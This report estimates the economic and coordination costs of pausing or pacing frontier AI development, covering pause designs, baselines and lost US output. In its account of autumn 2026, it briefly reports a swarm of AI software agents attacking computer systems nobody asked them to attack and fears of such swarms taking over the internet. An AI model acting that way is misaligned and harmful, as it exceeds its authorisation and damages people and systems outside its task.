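# The Economic and Coordination Costs of Pausing AI Development

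## What a pause is and what counts as a cost

A pause in AI development is a temporary halt to work on making frontier models more capable. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Existing models stay in use, including those behind chatbots and coding assistants. Pacing is a milder measure that limits how fast frontier models improve. Both ideas have circulated since 2023, and in the autumn of 2026 they reached the US Congress, the White House and the heads of the leading AI companies.

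The cost of a pause is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, the baseline. The comparison here uses a hypothetical case called the reference pause. In it, the United States, China and the other countries that host frontier compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to build and run AI models) halt frontier training for two years from 1 January 2027. Existing models remain available to customers during that time.

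### How a frontier model is made and sold

Researchers begin with experiments, training many small models to learn which designs and data work best. They then commit a very large block of chips to pretraining, the long run in which a new model learns to predict text. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions, write software and carry out multi-step tasks. Training covers all the computing work that produces a new model or improves an old one, and research compute is the compute used for training and experiments combined.

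After testing the model, the company sells access to it, usually through a monthly subscription or a charge based on how much text the model reads and writes. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Each answer also takes computing work, and inference brings in most of the revenue.

Current AI chips can train or run any model, as David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, points out in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026). A company can therefore change how it divides its chips among different jobs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen propose that companies log each job by type, separating research from inference for customers, inference for the company's own staff, and monitoring. Their hypothetical company gives 66% of its compute to capabilities research without restraints. Under pacing, the research share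 drops to 20%, and 51% of the compute serves customers. The percentages are illustrative, but in general, compute moved out of research remains available for other uses.

That division involves large sums. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A pause would free chips now used for research. If paying customers used them instead, the chips would keep much of their value, so the research part of the bill is not the cost of a pause. Customers probably would use them, at least at first. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. It is much less certain that demand would keep growing for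 two years if the models did not improve.

Research and inference also overlap. AI companies do some of their research by running inference on their own finished models, which write code and run experiments for the next ones.

### From the open letter to the autumn of 2026

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the idea made little sense then because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later models. He now believes that researchers can learn a lot about those dangers from current models, and that even an extra year or two before models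 reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, dates that essay to 12 September 2026, the end of a week in which an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned with a warning of catastrophe. Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and because a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed first placing outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each frontier company, then setting common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic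 countries, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

His competitors supported him within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Berkowitz points out that Anthropic is a large customer of Musk's data centres. Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would have a cost but said it would be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

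Much of the confusion since then comes from vocabulary. Reuters' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) described the three men as calling for a pause. Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting model training, and his follow-up essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The follow-up outlines a possible US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. It also reports that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would try a 14-day wait before using any frontier-advancing model for research on more capable ones, as Lotz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails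 in new essay*.

### Who wants a halt, who wants pacing and who wants neither

Krueger wants an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar begin with domestic law. Their bill, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and review processes in place. It would also ban superintelligence outright, meaning roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks or that could disempower humanity. When the two unveiled the bill on 23 September, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The November midterm elections have since changed who will control the next Congress.

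The AI Futures Project, a group that models the course of AI development, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate hard for an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the US would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Eli Lifland sets out this position in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Advocates of a halt therefore agree on stopping but differ on what should end the halt. Krueger sees nothing yet that would end it, Sanders and Casar would end it once there is a working regulator, and Lifland would let the outcome of a negotiation decide. This difference matters a lot for estimating costs, because an eight-month halt and an eight-year halt are very different policies.

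Amodei rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes him arguing that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. Lifland disagrees with him largely about how long a slowdown is needed. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary.

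The two also disagree about how much a given delay achieves. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model suggests that putting off one pretraining run by six weeks, with research carrying on meanwhile, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model somewhat understates the effect. Both could be right. Six weeks may be expensive for the company that waits and still buy the world very little time, and a halt to large training runs that left experiments untouched might have the same defect. (The estimate comes from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, so the exact number of days deserves little weight.)

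Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, oppose both a halt and pacing. Trump called the warnings of catastrophe a "hoax" in a phone call that Huang put on speaker at a conference on 14 September (Scribner, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, 2026). His main argument is that the US is competing with China for AI leadership, and he expects minimal regulation to keep the US ahead, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). He accepts some safeguards, and in September he signed an accord with company leaders that provides for internal and external reviews (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

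Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reproduces an account in which Huang advised the industry to "run as fast as you can" and simply hold products back until they are safe. Scribner notes that Huang also said a company should pause or pace its work if it feels that it is out of control. Nvidia sells the chips, so Huang has an obvious interest in avoiding a slowdown. Critics have accused those who call for a slowdown of self-interest too. The investor Michael Burry, whom Slashdot also cites, suspects that their talk of slowing down could mask growth that is already weakening. If he is right, the baseline is lower than the companies claim, and a pause would cost less than it appears to.

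### The kinds of cost

Altman, Trump and Amodei had different losses in mind when they talked about what a slowdown would cost. Altman meant a change in a company's priorities, Trump meant national wealth and position, and Amodei meant benefits that people would go without. Some of these are losses to everyone, while others are one party's loss and another's gain, so anyone estimating the total has to separate the two kinds before adding them up. The figures in the examples below are invented.

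**Lost output and transfers.** Output is the goods and services that an economy produces. Suppose an engineering firm would have used a 2027 model to complete ten more bridge designs, and without that model it completes none of them. The lost output is the value of those ten designs minus the value of whatever the engineers do instead. Now suppose the halt frees so many chips that the rent for one falls from $3 an hour to $2. For each hour that was already being rented, a dollar moves from the chip's owner to the customer, which is a transfer and not lost output. The transfer may still bankrupt an owner who bought the chips with borrowed money, and a government may have good reason to care about that.

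**Delay and permanent loss.** Suppose a company expects to earn $100 million from a product in 2027, and a pause moves that income to 2029. Money that arrives later is worth less. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the two-year wait cuts the value to $100 million ÷ 1.05², or about $90.7 million, so the delay costs about $9.3 million. If customers have solved the problem some other way by 2029 and nobody wants the product, the company loses the whole $100 million, more than ten times as much. Optimists and pessimists about a pause can easily misunderstand each other if they don't say which outcome they are assuming.

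A private cost falls on a particular person or company. Social cost is the net loss to everyone, including people who had no part in the transaction. Suppose a developer cancels a data centre that would have earned a profit of $10 million a year, but whose gas turbines would have done $2 million a year of damage to the neighbours' health. The developer's private cost is $10 million a year, and the social cost is $8 million a year if nothing else changes.

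A pause in AI development involves both the cost of stopping work and the cost of getting everyone to stop. If a laboratory gives up research worth $20 million, and the government spends $1 million on inspectors and lawyers to confirm that it has done so, the pause itself costs $20 million and arranging it costs $1 million. The two costs do not rise and fall together. Governments can spend years and money negotiating an agreement that collapses before anyone stops work.

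### Why lost profits and lower share prices are one loss

The easiest way to exaggerate the cost of a pause is to count the same loss under two names. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price roughly reflects the present value of those profits, that is, what they are worth today after discounting. Take a company that would lose $100 million of profit at the end of each of the two years of a pause, and nothing afterwards. At 5% a year the present value of the loss is:

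$100 million ÷ 1.05 + $100 million ÷ 1.05² ≈ $95.2 million + $90.7 million ≈ $186 million

If investors expected no pause and then become certain that one will happen, the company's market value falls by about $186 million that day. Adding this fall to the $186 million of lost profits counts the same loss twice, giving a total of $372 million.

The fall in the shares' value today and the profits missing later are the same loss. A shareholder who keeps the shares bears it through smaller payouts over the next two years. One who sells on the day of the news bears it at once, and the buyer, who will receive the smaller payouts, is no worse off because they paid a correspondingly lower price.

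A share price is also a noisy forecast of future profits. If investors had put the chance of the pause at only 10%, the same company would have lost about $19 million of market value, and prices move for many reasons unrelated to AI policy. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% two days after Amodei's September essay, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). That fall was at most a revised guess about future profits, so adding it to a separate estimate of those profits would count the same loss twice.

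Wages, profits and taxes can be double-counted in the same way. Suppose a pause removes $100 million of output, of which $60 million would have gone to workers, $25 million to shareholders and $15 million to the government in tax. Adding these three sums to the lost output gives $200 million, again twice the real figure, because they are the same $100 million divided among its recipients. Likewise, when a cloud company cancels an order for chips, the fall in its capital spending (its outlay on lasting assets) is the same money as the chipmaker's lost revenue. An estimate should report all of these figures so that a government can see who will be hurt and how badly, but it should count each loss only once in the total.

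## Specifying the pause and the path without it

The cost of a pause depends on its terms, which public debate mostly leaves out. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows how even the milder idea of pacing would work in practice, so opponents attack measures that nobody proposed and supporters promise benefits it would not bring. Anyone estimating the cost has to decide which work stops, above what size of model or company, for how long, who must comply, what happens to the freed chips, and how the pause ends. They also need a baseline for what would happen without a pause, and the choice of baseline can change the estimate as much as any of those decisions.

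### The terms that fix the cost

The choice of activity matters a great deal because companies can replace one kind of research with another. A rule against large pretraining runs leaves researchers free to run small experiments, generate training data and improve finished models with further training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, treats progress in AI software as the joint product of research labour and research compute, using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

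progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company cuts research from 66% of its compute to 20%. If it keeps all its researchers, the formula implies that it would still progress at about 58% of its former speed. The true figure would probably be lower, because AI running on the same chips now does some of the research.

Regulators also need a threshold, which they often base on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), a bill in the California legislature, sets it at 10²⁵ operations. Its cap on research compute would apply only to developers that have crossed this threshold and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill but worry about what it leaves out. They think training methods are improving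 so fast that a new model below the threshold can probably outperform an older, larger one, so a frontier company could do much of its research with small models. The company might also let a startup do the research and then take back the results.

Covering all of a company's research would close the first gap, but it would stop more work and so cost more. A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would grow from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030.

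The way a halt ends affects how much time is ultimately lost. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a single frontier laboratory that normally uses half its chips for research and whose compute doubles every six months whatever the regulator does. If the laboratory starts its research a year late, it has four times as many chips and can follow its original schedule with an eighth of them. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. After a two-year halt, the laboratory would have sixteen times as many chips, so putting half of them back into research would make it four times as fast as before the halt.

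That is an upper estimate, because companies forbidden to train would have less reason to buy chips. Still, a two-year halt might set AI back by less than two years. The shorter delay would be better for people waiting for AI's benefits but worse for safety. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes stored-up compute as "dry tinder" that could set off very fast progress when an international agreement collapses.

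### The main designs

The AI Futures Project suggests that a government could require companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers and leave any excess idle. This is the simplest halt to enforce, and it is also generous to customers. Companies could not train anything during the halt, although they might stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers would keep making inference cheaper.

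The amount of extra service customers would get from a halt depends on their current share of the compute. Gan assumes 45%, so a halt would slightly more than double their service. Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company gives customers only 19%, so their service could increase four- or fivefold. Customers might not want five times as much of an unchanged model at a price close to today's. Gan allows for this by assuming that the value of the service rises with the square root of the compute behind it, so slightly more than doubling the compute raises the value to customers by about 49%. But customers would lose the better models they would otherwise have had.

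If the freed chips go to safety research instead, customers have the same compute as before. In Gan's version, safety research rises from 5% of compute to 55%. This halt costs the company more, since those chips earn nothing, and it is harder to regulate because a lot of research makes models both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results from their safety compute, so that competitors shared any gain in capability. It concedes that companies might then keep their best methods out of the safety work, making it less useful. A regulator could also take the chips for safety research from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that this leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, so present customers lose compute but future customers don't have to wait longer for those capabilities.

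A cap on research compute lets some capability research continue. In the AI Futures Project's example, companies must use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Dean and Larsen consider a cap of 15%. SB 27 would introduce a cap in April 2027 but does not yet specify a percentage. A company under a cap can keep its research team together, which would be harder under a full halt.

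Under a waiting period, a company may sell a new model as soon as it is ready, but for a set time may not use it in its own research on more capable models. This frees no chips. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days at first, with a government agency able to lengthen the period, and the AI Futures Project has suggested nine months. The commercial cost should be fairly small because revenue from the new model starts on time, but enforcement may be more difficult. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors would need an account of the company's compute even for this rule, since the company could otherwise run its newest model on unmonitored chips. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer caps, which slow research at once, but would ideally combine them with waiting periods,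 which take effect later.

A ban on new data centres, which some places already want in their own area, would still let companies do research on all the chips they have. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a rough idea of the effect. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI model can complete with a given reliability. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so two years of progress would take four. This holds only if AI cannot greatly speed up AI research without more chips, an assumption the paper describes as contestable. A construction ban would therefore cut investment early and delay AI later, roughly the reverse of a training halt.

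### How much time the milder measures buy

The AI Futures Project has used a forecasting model to estimate what several of these measures would achieve. The first three rows below come from Lifland and the last from Dean and Larsen.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day waiting period for every new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
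| 14 day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 15% cap on research compute from January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself |

Anthropic is trying two of these measures voluntarily, the 14-day wait and the pretraining delay. The delay runs from November to January, and Amodei says the company wanted to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) before going ahead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his statement. One commenter there asks whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used the chips for later stages of training anyway, which outsiders cannot easily tell. Another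 points out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work, so it was giving something up.

Even a sincere delay of this kind would slow progress only a little, because it holds up one step while the rest of the research continues. Researchers can spend the six weeks testing ideas on the idle chips, so the run that begins in January uses better methods than a November run would have and produces a better model. Lifland estimates that the company would make up 39 or 40 of the 42 days. The delay also happens only once, whereas the 14-day wait applies to every new model, and the days lost to it accumulate because each model helps to build the next.

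All of these numbers are very uncertain, and Lifland's are medians of wide distributions. The figures for the longer waiting period assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls a generous assumption. The 14-day figures assume that the wait stays in place throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

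The model also assumes fast progress. Lifland and his co-authors on SB 27 give median dates in 2027 for AI that matches the best human AI researchers. If such AI takes much longer to arrive, waiting periods will probably achieve less, since their effect depends on AI speeding up its own development. The group also campaigns for stronger measures than Anthropic's, so estimates from someone with no stake in the argument would be useful. The ranking looks more reliable than the exact delays, because it is hard to see how postponing one run could slow research as much as a rule that applies to every model.

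### The path without a pause

Forecasts of AI spending without a pause vary widely. Pessimists usually cite an October estimate by Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm. It expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and a further $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Against that $7 trillion, it expects no more than $3.6 trillion of revenue from businesses and consumers to reach the data centres by 2030. Hong (2026) explains in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* that the data centres' owners would need $8.5 trillion to cover their spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. Gartner thinks they may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of the investment by the end of 2030.

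Comparing $7 trillion with $3.6 trillion makes the business look somewhat worse than it is, because a data centre that opens in 2030 earns nearly all its revenue later. Gartner still expects the 12% return, but not before the end of 2032. More important for a baseline, its warning of write-downs applies if providers keep spending at their present pace. If the revenue forecast is right, investors will probably notice before 2030 and spend less, so $7 trillion is a better estimate of planned spending than of likely spending.

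MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, expect a slowdown even without a pause. They blame the market fall of November 2026 on overinvestment rather than fear of regulation, and argue that existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses. Forecasts of growth are just as easy to find. Shepherd (2026), in *AI infrastructure spending to top $2 trillion next year*, reports a November forecast from Gartner that is hard to reconcile with the firm's own forecast of $6 trillion over four years, unless the two count different kinds of spending. Part of the increase comes from more expensive memory chips, which raise spending without adding computing power, so a baseline should track compute as well as dollars.

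Chips and power limit the baseline too. A company with plenty of money still has to wait for equipment, construction and a grid connection. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to complete and that investors facing uncertain returns will want to see results from one project before paying for the next. Slower growth in compute means slower AI progress in the baseline, so a pause forgoes less progress. But while chips are scarce, the ones that a pause frees are worth more to customers. The baseline should also include new rules. If California's cap took effect in April 2027, it would already have stopped some of the research that a pause would stop.

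The table shows how much the choice can matter. The boom path rises steadily to $1.8 trillion in 2030 and adds up to Gartner's $6 trillion over the four years. The other two rows are invented.

| AI capital spending | 2027 | 2028 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom, no pause | $1.2 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| Slump, no pause | $0.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| With a pause | $0.6 trillion | $0.6 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

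Measured against the boom, the pause cuts investment by $1.4 trillion. Against the slump it cuts investment by $0.2 trillion, a seventh as much, though the policy and the spending under it are identical. (These are falls in spending, and the lost output is smaller.)

Keeping the bottom row fixed exaggerates the contrast a little. In a slump, customers would probably buy less AI, so spending under the pause would be lower too. If that spending were $0.5 trillion a year, the pause would cut investment by $0.4 trillion, still less than a third of the figure for the boom.

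Some of the cancelled investment might count as a saving. MacCarthy and Klaus cite the analyst Paul Kedrosky's suggestion that the backlash against data centres might save AI companies "from themselves". They imagine an industry that plans 1,000 data centres when it can support only 100. Stopping the other 900 before construction would save most of their cost. A real pause would not be so selective, and nobody knows in advance which projects would have failed.

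An honest estimate therefore uses at least two baselines and keeps to one throughout each calculation. A slump with fewer new chips would probably also delay dangerous AI, so a pause would prevent less harm in a slump than in a boom. A supporter of a pause might be tempted to count the cost against a slump and the danger avoided against a boom. An opponent could make the opposite mistake, counting the lost profits from a boom and the lower risk from a slump.

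### The reference pause

The full terms of the reference pause are as follows:

- From 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028, every company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations stops all training and experiments meant to make models more capable, however small. No other developer may train a model above that line.
- The United States, China and the other countries that host frontier compute enforce the rule, and everyone complies.
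- Existing models stay on sale. Companies may fix faults, do safety research and make inference cheaper.
- Freed chips go to customers who will pay for them, to safety research, or stand idle. Companies may still build data centres.
- The halt ends on the stated date without further conditions, and companies may then use all the compute they have for research.

A government worried about stockpiled chips would probably not choose that ending. The fixed date makes the costs easier to calculate, because investors know when research will resume and can plan for it. The start date is also unrealistic because it leaves no time to negotiate. The AI Futures Project warns that in an international halt without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while, which would interrupt service to customers and cost far more. The reference pause avoids this by assuming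 that inspectors can already distinguish training from inference.

Two variants keep the same dates and terms but bind fewer parties. In one, a single leading American company stops and all its competitors continue. In the other, all American companies stop, wherever their chips are, while the rest of the world continues.

According to Amodei, American frontier companies are only months apart, and the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. In both variants, competitors would probably overtake the pausing party well before a two-year unilateral pause ended. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about the American lead because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. But Parrack argues for pacing, under which American companies continue their research. During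 a full halt, they could use their chips to serve customers but not to advance the American frontier, and the extra compute would help them catch up only after the halt ended.

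## Estimating the fall in investment and output

The reference pause forbids frontier training but lets companies keep building data centres, so the fall in investment depends on how much they would still want to build. The loss of output is much smaller, because American companies buy most of the equipment abroad. The estimate covers the United States, which publishes detailed figures, and counts only lost spending and production. The value of the better models people would have had is a separate cost.

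### What companies are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on lasting assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiles the figures from the companies' results. Microsoft's quarterly figure in the table is the four-company total minus the other three companies' figures.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Company's forecast for 2026 |
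|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | $170 billion |
| Total | over $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' spending will probably reach a trillion dollars, "barring some serious 'pacing'" of AI. Morgan Stanley, which also counts Oracle, forecasts $1.1 trillion for 2027, according to Stocktwits' *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP*.

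These totals are a poor starting point for a national estimate because they cover spending in every country and include spending unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion. Federal Reserve staff (2026) add that hyperscalers increasingly lease data centres, which makes the totals even harder to interpret.

The national accounts avoid some of these problems. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Furman, a Harvard economist, puts US investment in data centres, and in the computers and communications equipment that fill them, at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP). Some of that investment would have happened without an AI boom, so Furman attributes only the spending above its 2015–2022 trend to the boom. This excess had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter, or roughly $440 billion a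 year.

### Why imports shrink the contribution to growth

GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians calculate it by adding up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, and then subtracting imports. They subtract imports because investment and the other totals include foreign-made goods, not because imports do harm.

Alphabet says about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. Furman assumes that about 90% of computers are imported, but only 10% of construction. Of a $100 million project with Alphabet's mix, about $62 million would therefore go to foreign suppliers and $38 million would count towards US GDP. For the boom as a whole, Furman uses an import share of 75%, and he thinks the true figure could be higher. *The Data Center Pause We Need* (Bernstein and Bloom, 2026) puts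 the imported share of servers alone at well over 95%.

Much of the disagreement about how much AI drives growth is about whether estimates subtract imports. Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, but he warned that growth without the boom would probably not have been close to zero (Fortune, 2025). For the same six months, Bloomberg Economics estimated a contribution of about 1 percentage point after subtracting imports (Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

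More recent estimates also vary. Federal Reserve economists estimate that AI contributed a net 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for imports (Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo has a higher estimate of about 1.3 points of recent growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026).

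In the third quarter, AI investment net of imports added almost nothing to growth. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports the Commerce Department's first estimate, in which the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% and investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%. Using the revised data, the economist Menzie Chinn finds in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that AI-related investment and AI-related imports were about equal. His figures leave out data-centre construction, which is mostly domestic. Analysts quoted in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off growth, but they connect this unusual surge with a 15% tariff on polysilicon products due on 4 December. Buyers who rushed to beat the tariff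 will presumably import less afterwards.

An industry's contribution to growth measures the increase in its spending. If an industry spends $840 billion this year and $840 billion next year, it contributes nothing to next year's growth, even though its builders are just as busy. A pause that only stopped AI investment from rising would therefore eliminate that investment's contribution to growth without cancelling any existing jobs or orders.

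The more useful figure for estimating the cost of a pause is how much the boom has raised GDP. Furman estimates this with FRB/US, a model of the US economy that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. He adds the above-trend spending to the model and assumes that 75% of it goes on imports and that the Federal Reserve raises interest rates as it usually would. By the third quarter of 2026, the buildout alone had raised GDP by about 0.3%. Including the rise in AI share prices, which makes households richer and encourages them to spend, brings the total to about 0.6%.

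### How AI companies divide their compute

A halt to training removes the demand for research compute and leaves the demand for inference. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Anthropic leaned more towards research. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, which makes the research share 60%. (The figures rest on press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year, and Epoch worked out the inference part from the reported profit margin.)

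The reference pause covers experiments as well as final training runs, so it could remove the whole research share of compute demand. A ban on final runs alone would remove much less. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) finds that companies use most of their research compute for other work.

But the frontier companies use only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. If they used a little under half of all AI compute, and a little over half of that went to research, frontier research used about a quarter of the total.

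That one-quarter share is of chips already in place, but investment goes to new ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding compute faster than the rest of the world, so their share of new chips should be larger. However, growing sales may have shifted more of their compute to inference since 2025, as happened at OpenAI the year before, which would lower the figure. About 30% of new investment seems a reasonable middle estimate.

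The estimate could also be far too low. A company that starts building a data centre today, to open in 2028, expects to run 2028's models in it. If customers would pay for the extra capacity only because those models are better than today's, the investment depends on frontier research even though no models will be trained there.

### Working out the estimate

Multiplying five numbers gives a year's lost output:

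lost output = spending at risk × share dependent on frontier research × cut in that share × share spent in the US × multiplier

The spending at risk depends on the baseline. The low value, $500 billion, is roughly what the AI boom alone would amount to if, as Furman expects, above-trend spending reaches 1.6% of GDP by the end of 2026 and then stays there. The middle value, $840 billion, is current investment in all data centres. The high value is about $1.2 trillion a year, or 3.63% of today's US GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection in which spending averages that share of GDP from 2025 to 2032 and totals $10.3 trillion. In a severe slump, the spending at risk would fall below $500 billion.

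The size of the cut is harder to judge. Companies might keep ordering, because the reference pause has a fixed end date and anyone who wants a large data centre in January 2029 has to build it during the halt. Alphabet also had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, according to Fitzgerald, though these run over several years and cover more than AI chips.

Cloud companies have less reason to buy new chips when customers take over the freed ones. Orders hold up only if demand for inference is large enough to use both the freed chips and the new ones. Companies are also getting more work out of each chip. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6 times. The reference pause allows efficiency work to continue, so the same customers would need fewer chips each year. The estimate uses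 a cut of 60%, with 30% and 80% as the low and high values.

The multiplier accounts for further changes in spending, such as when an electrician loses work and eats out less. Furman's results imply a multiplier of about one, because a quarter of 1.3% of GDP is roughly 0.3%, which is also how much the buildout raised GDP in his simulation. His figure already accounts for the Federal Reserve's response. This report uses a range of 0.7 to 1.3 for the multiplier.

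| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending at risk, per year | $500 billion | $840 billion | $1,200 billion |
| Share dependent on frontier research | 20% | 30% | 75% |
| Cut in that share | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Fall in US investment | $30 billion | $151 billion | $720 billion |
| Share spent in the US | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Multiplier | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Lost US output, per year | $3 billion | $38 billion | $328 billion |
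| As a share of GDP | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The three columns are far apart because each multiplies five inputs that all lean the same way, which is unlikely to happen in reality. The loss in the middle case is small because about $113 billion of the $151 billion that companies don't spend would have gone to suppliers abroad, many of them in Taiwan. The loss for the world as a whole is larger.

To find out which input matters most, one can start from the middle case and change a single number at a time.

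| Input changed | Lost output at its low value | Lost output at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Spending at risk | $23 billion | $54 billion |
| Share dependent on frontier research | $25 billion | $95 billion |
| Cut in that share | $19 billion | $50 billion |
| Share spent in the US | $23 billion | $53 billion |
| Multiplier | $26 billion | $49 billion |

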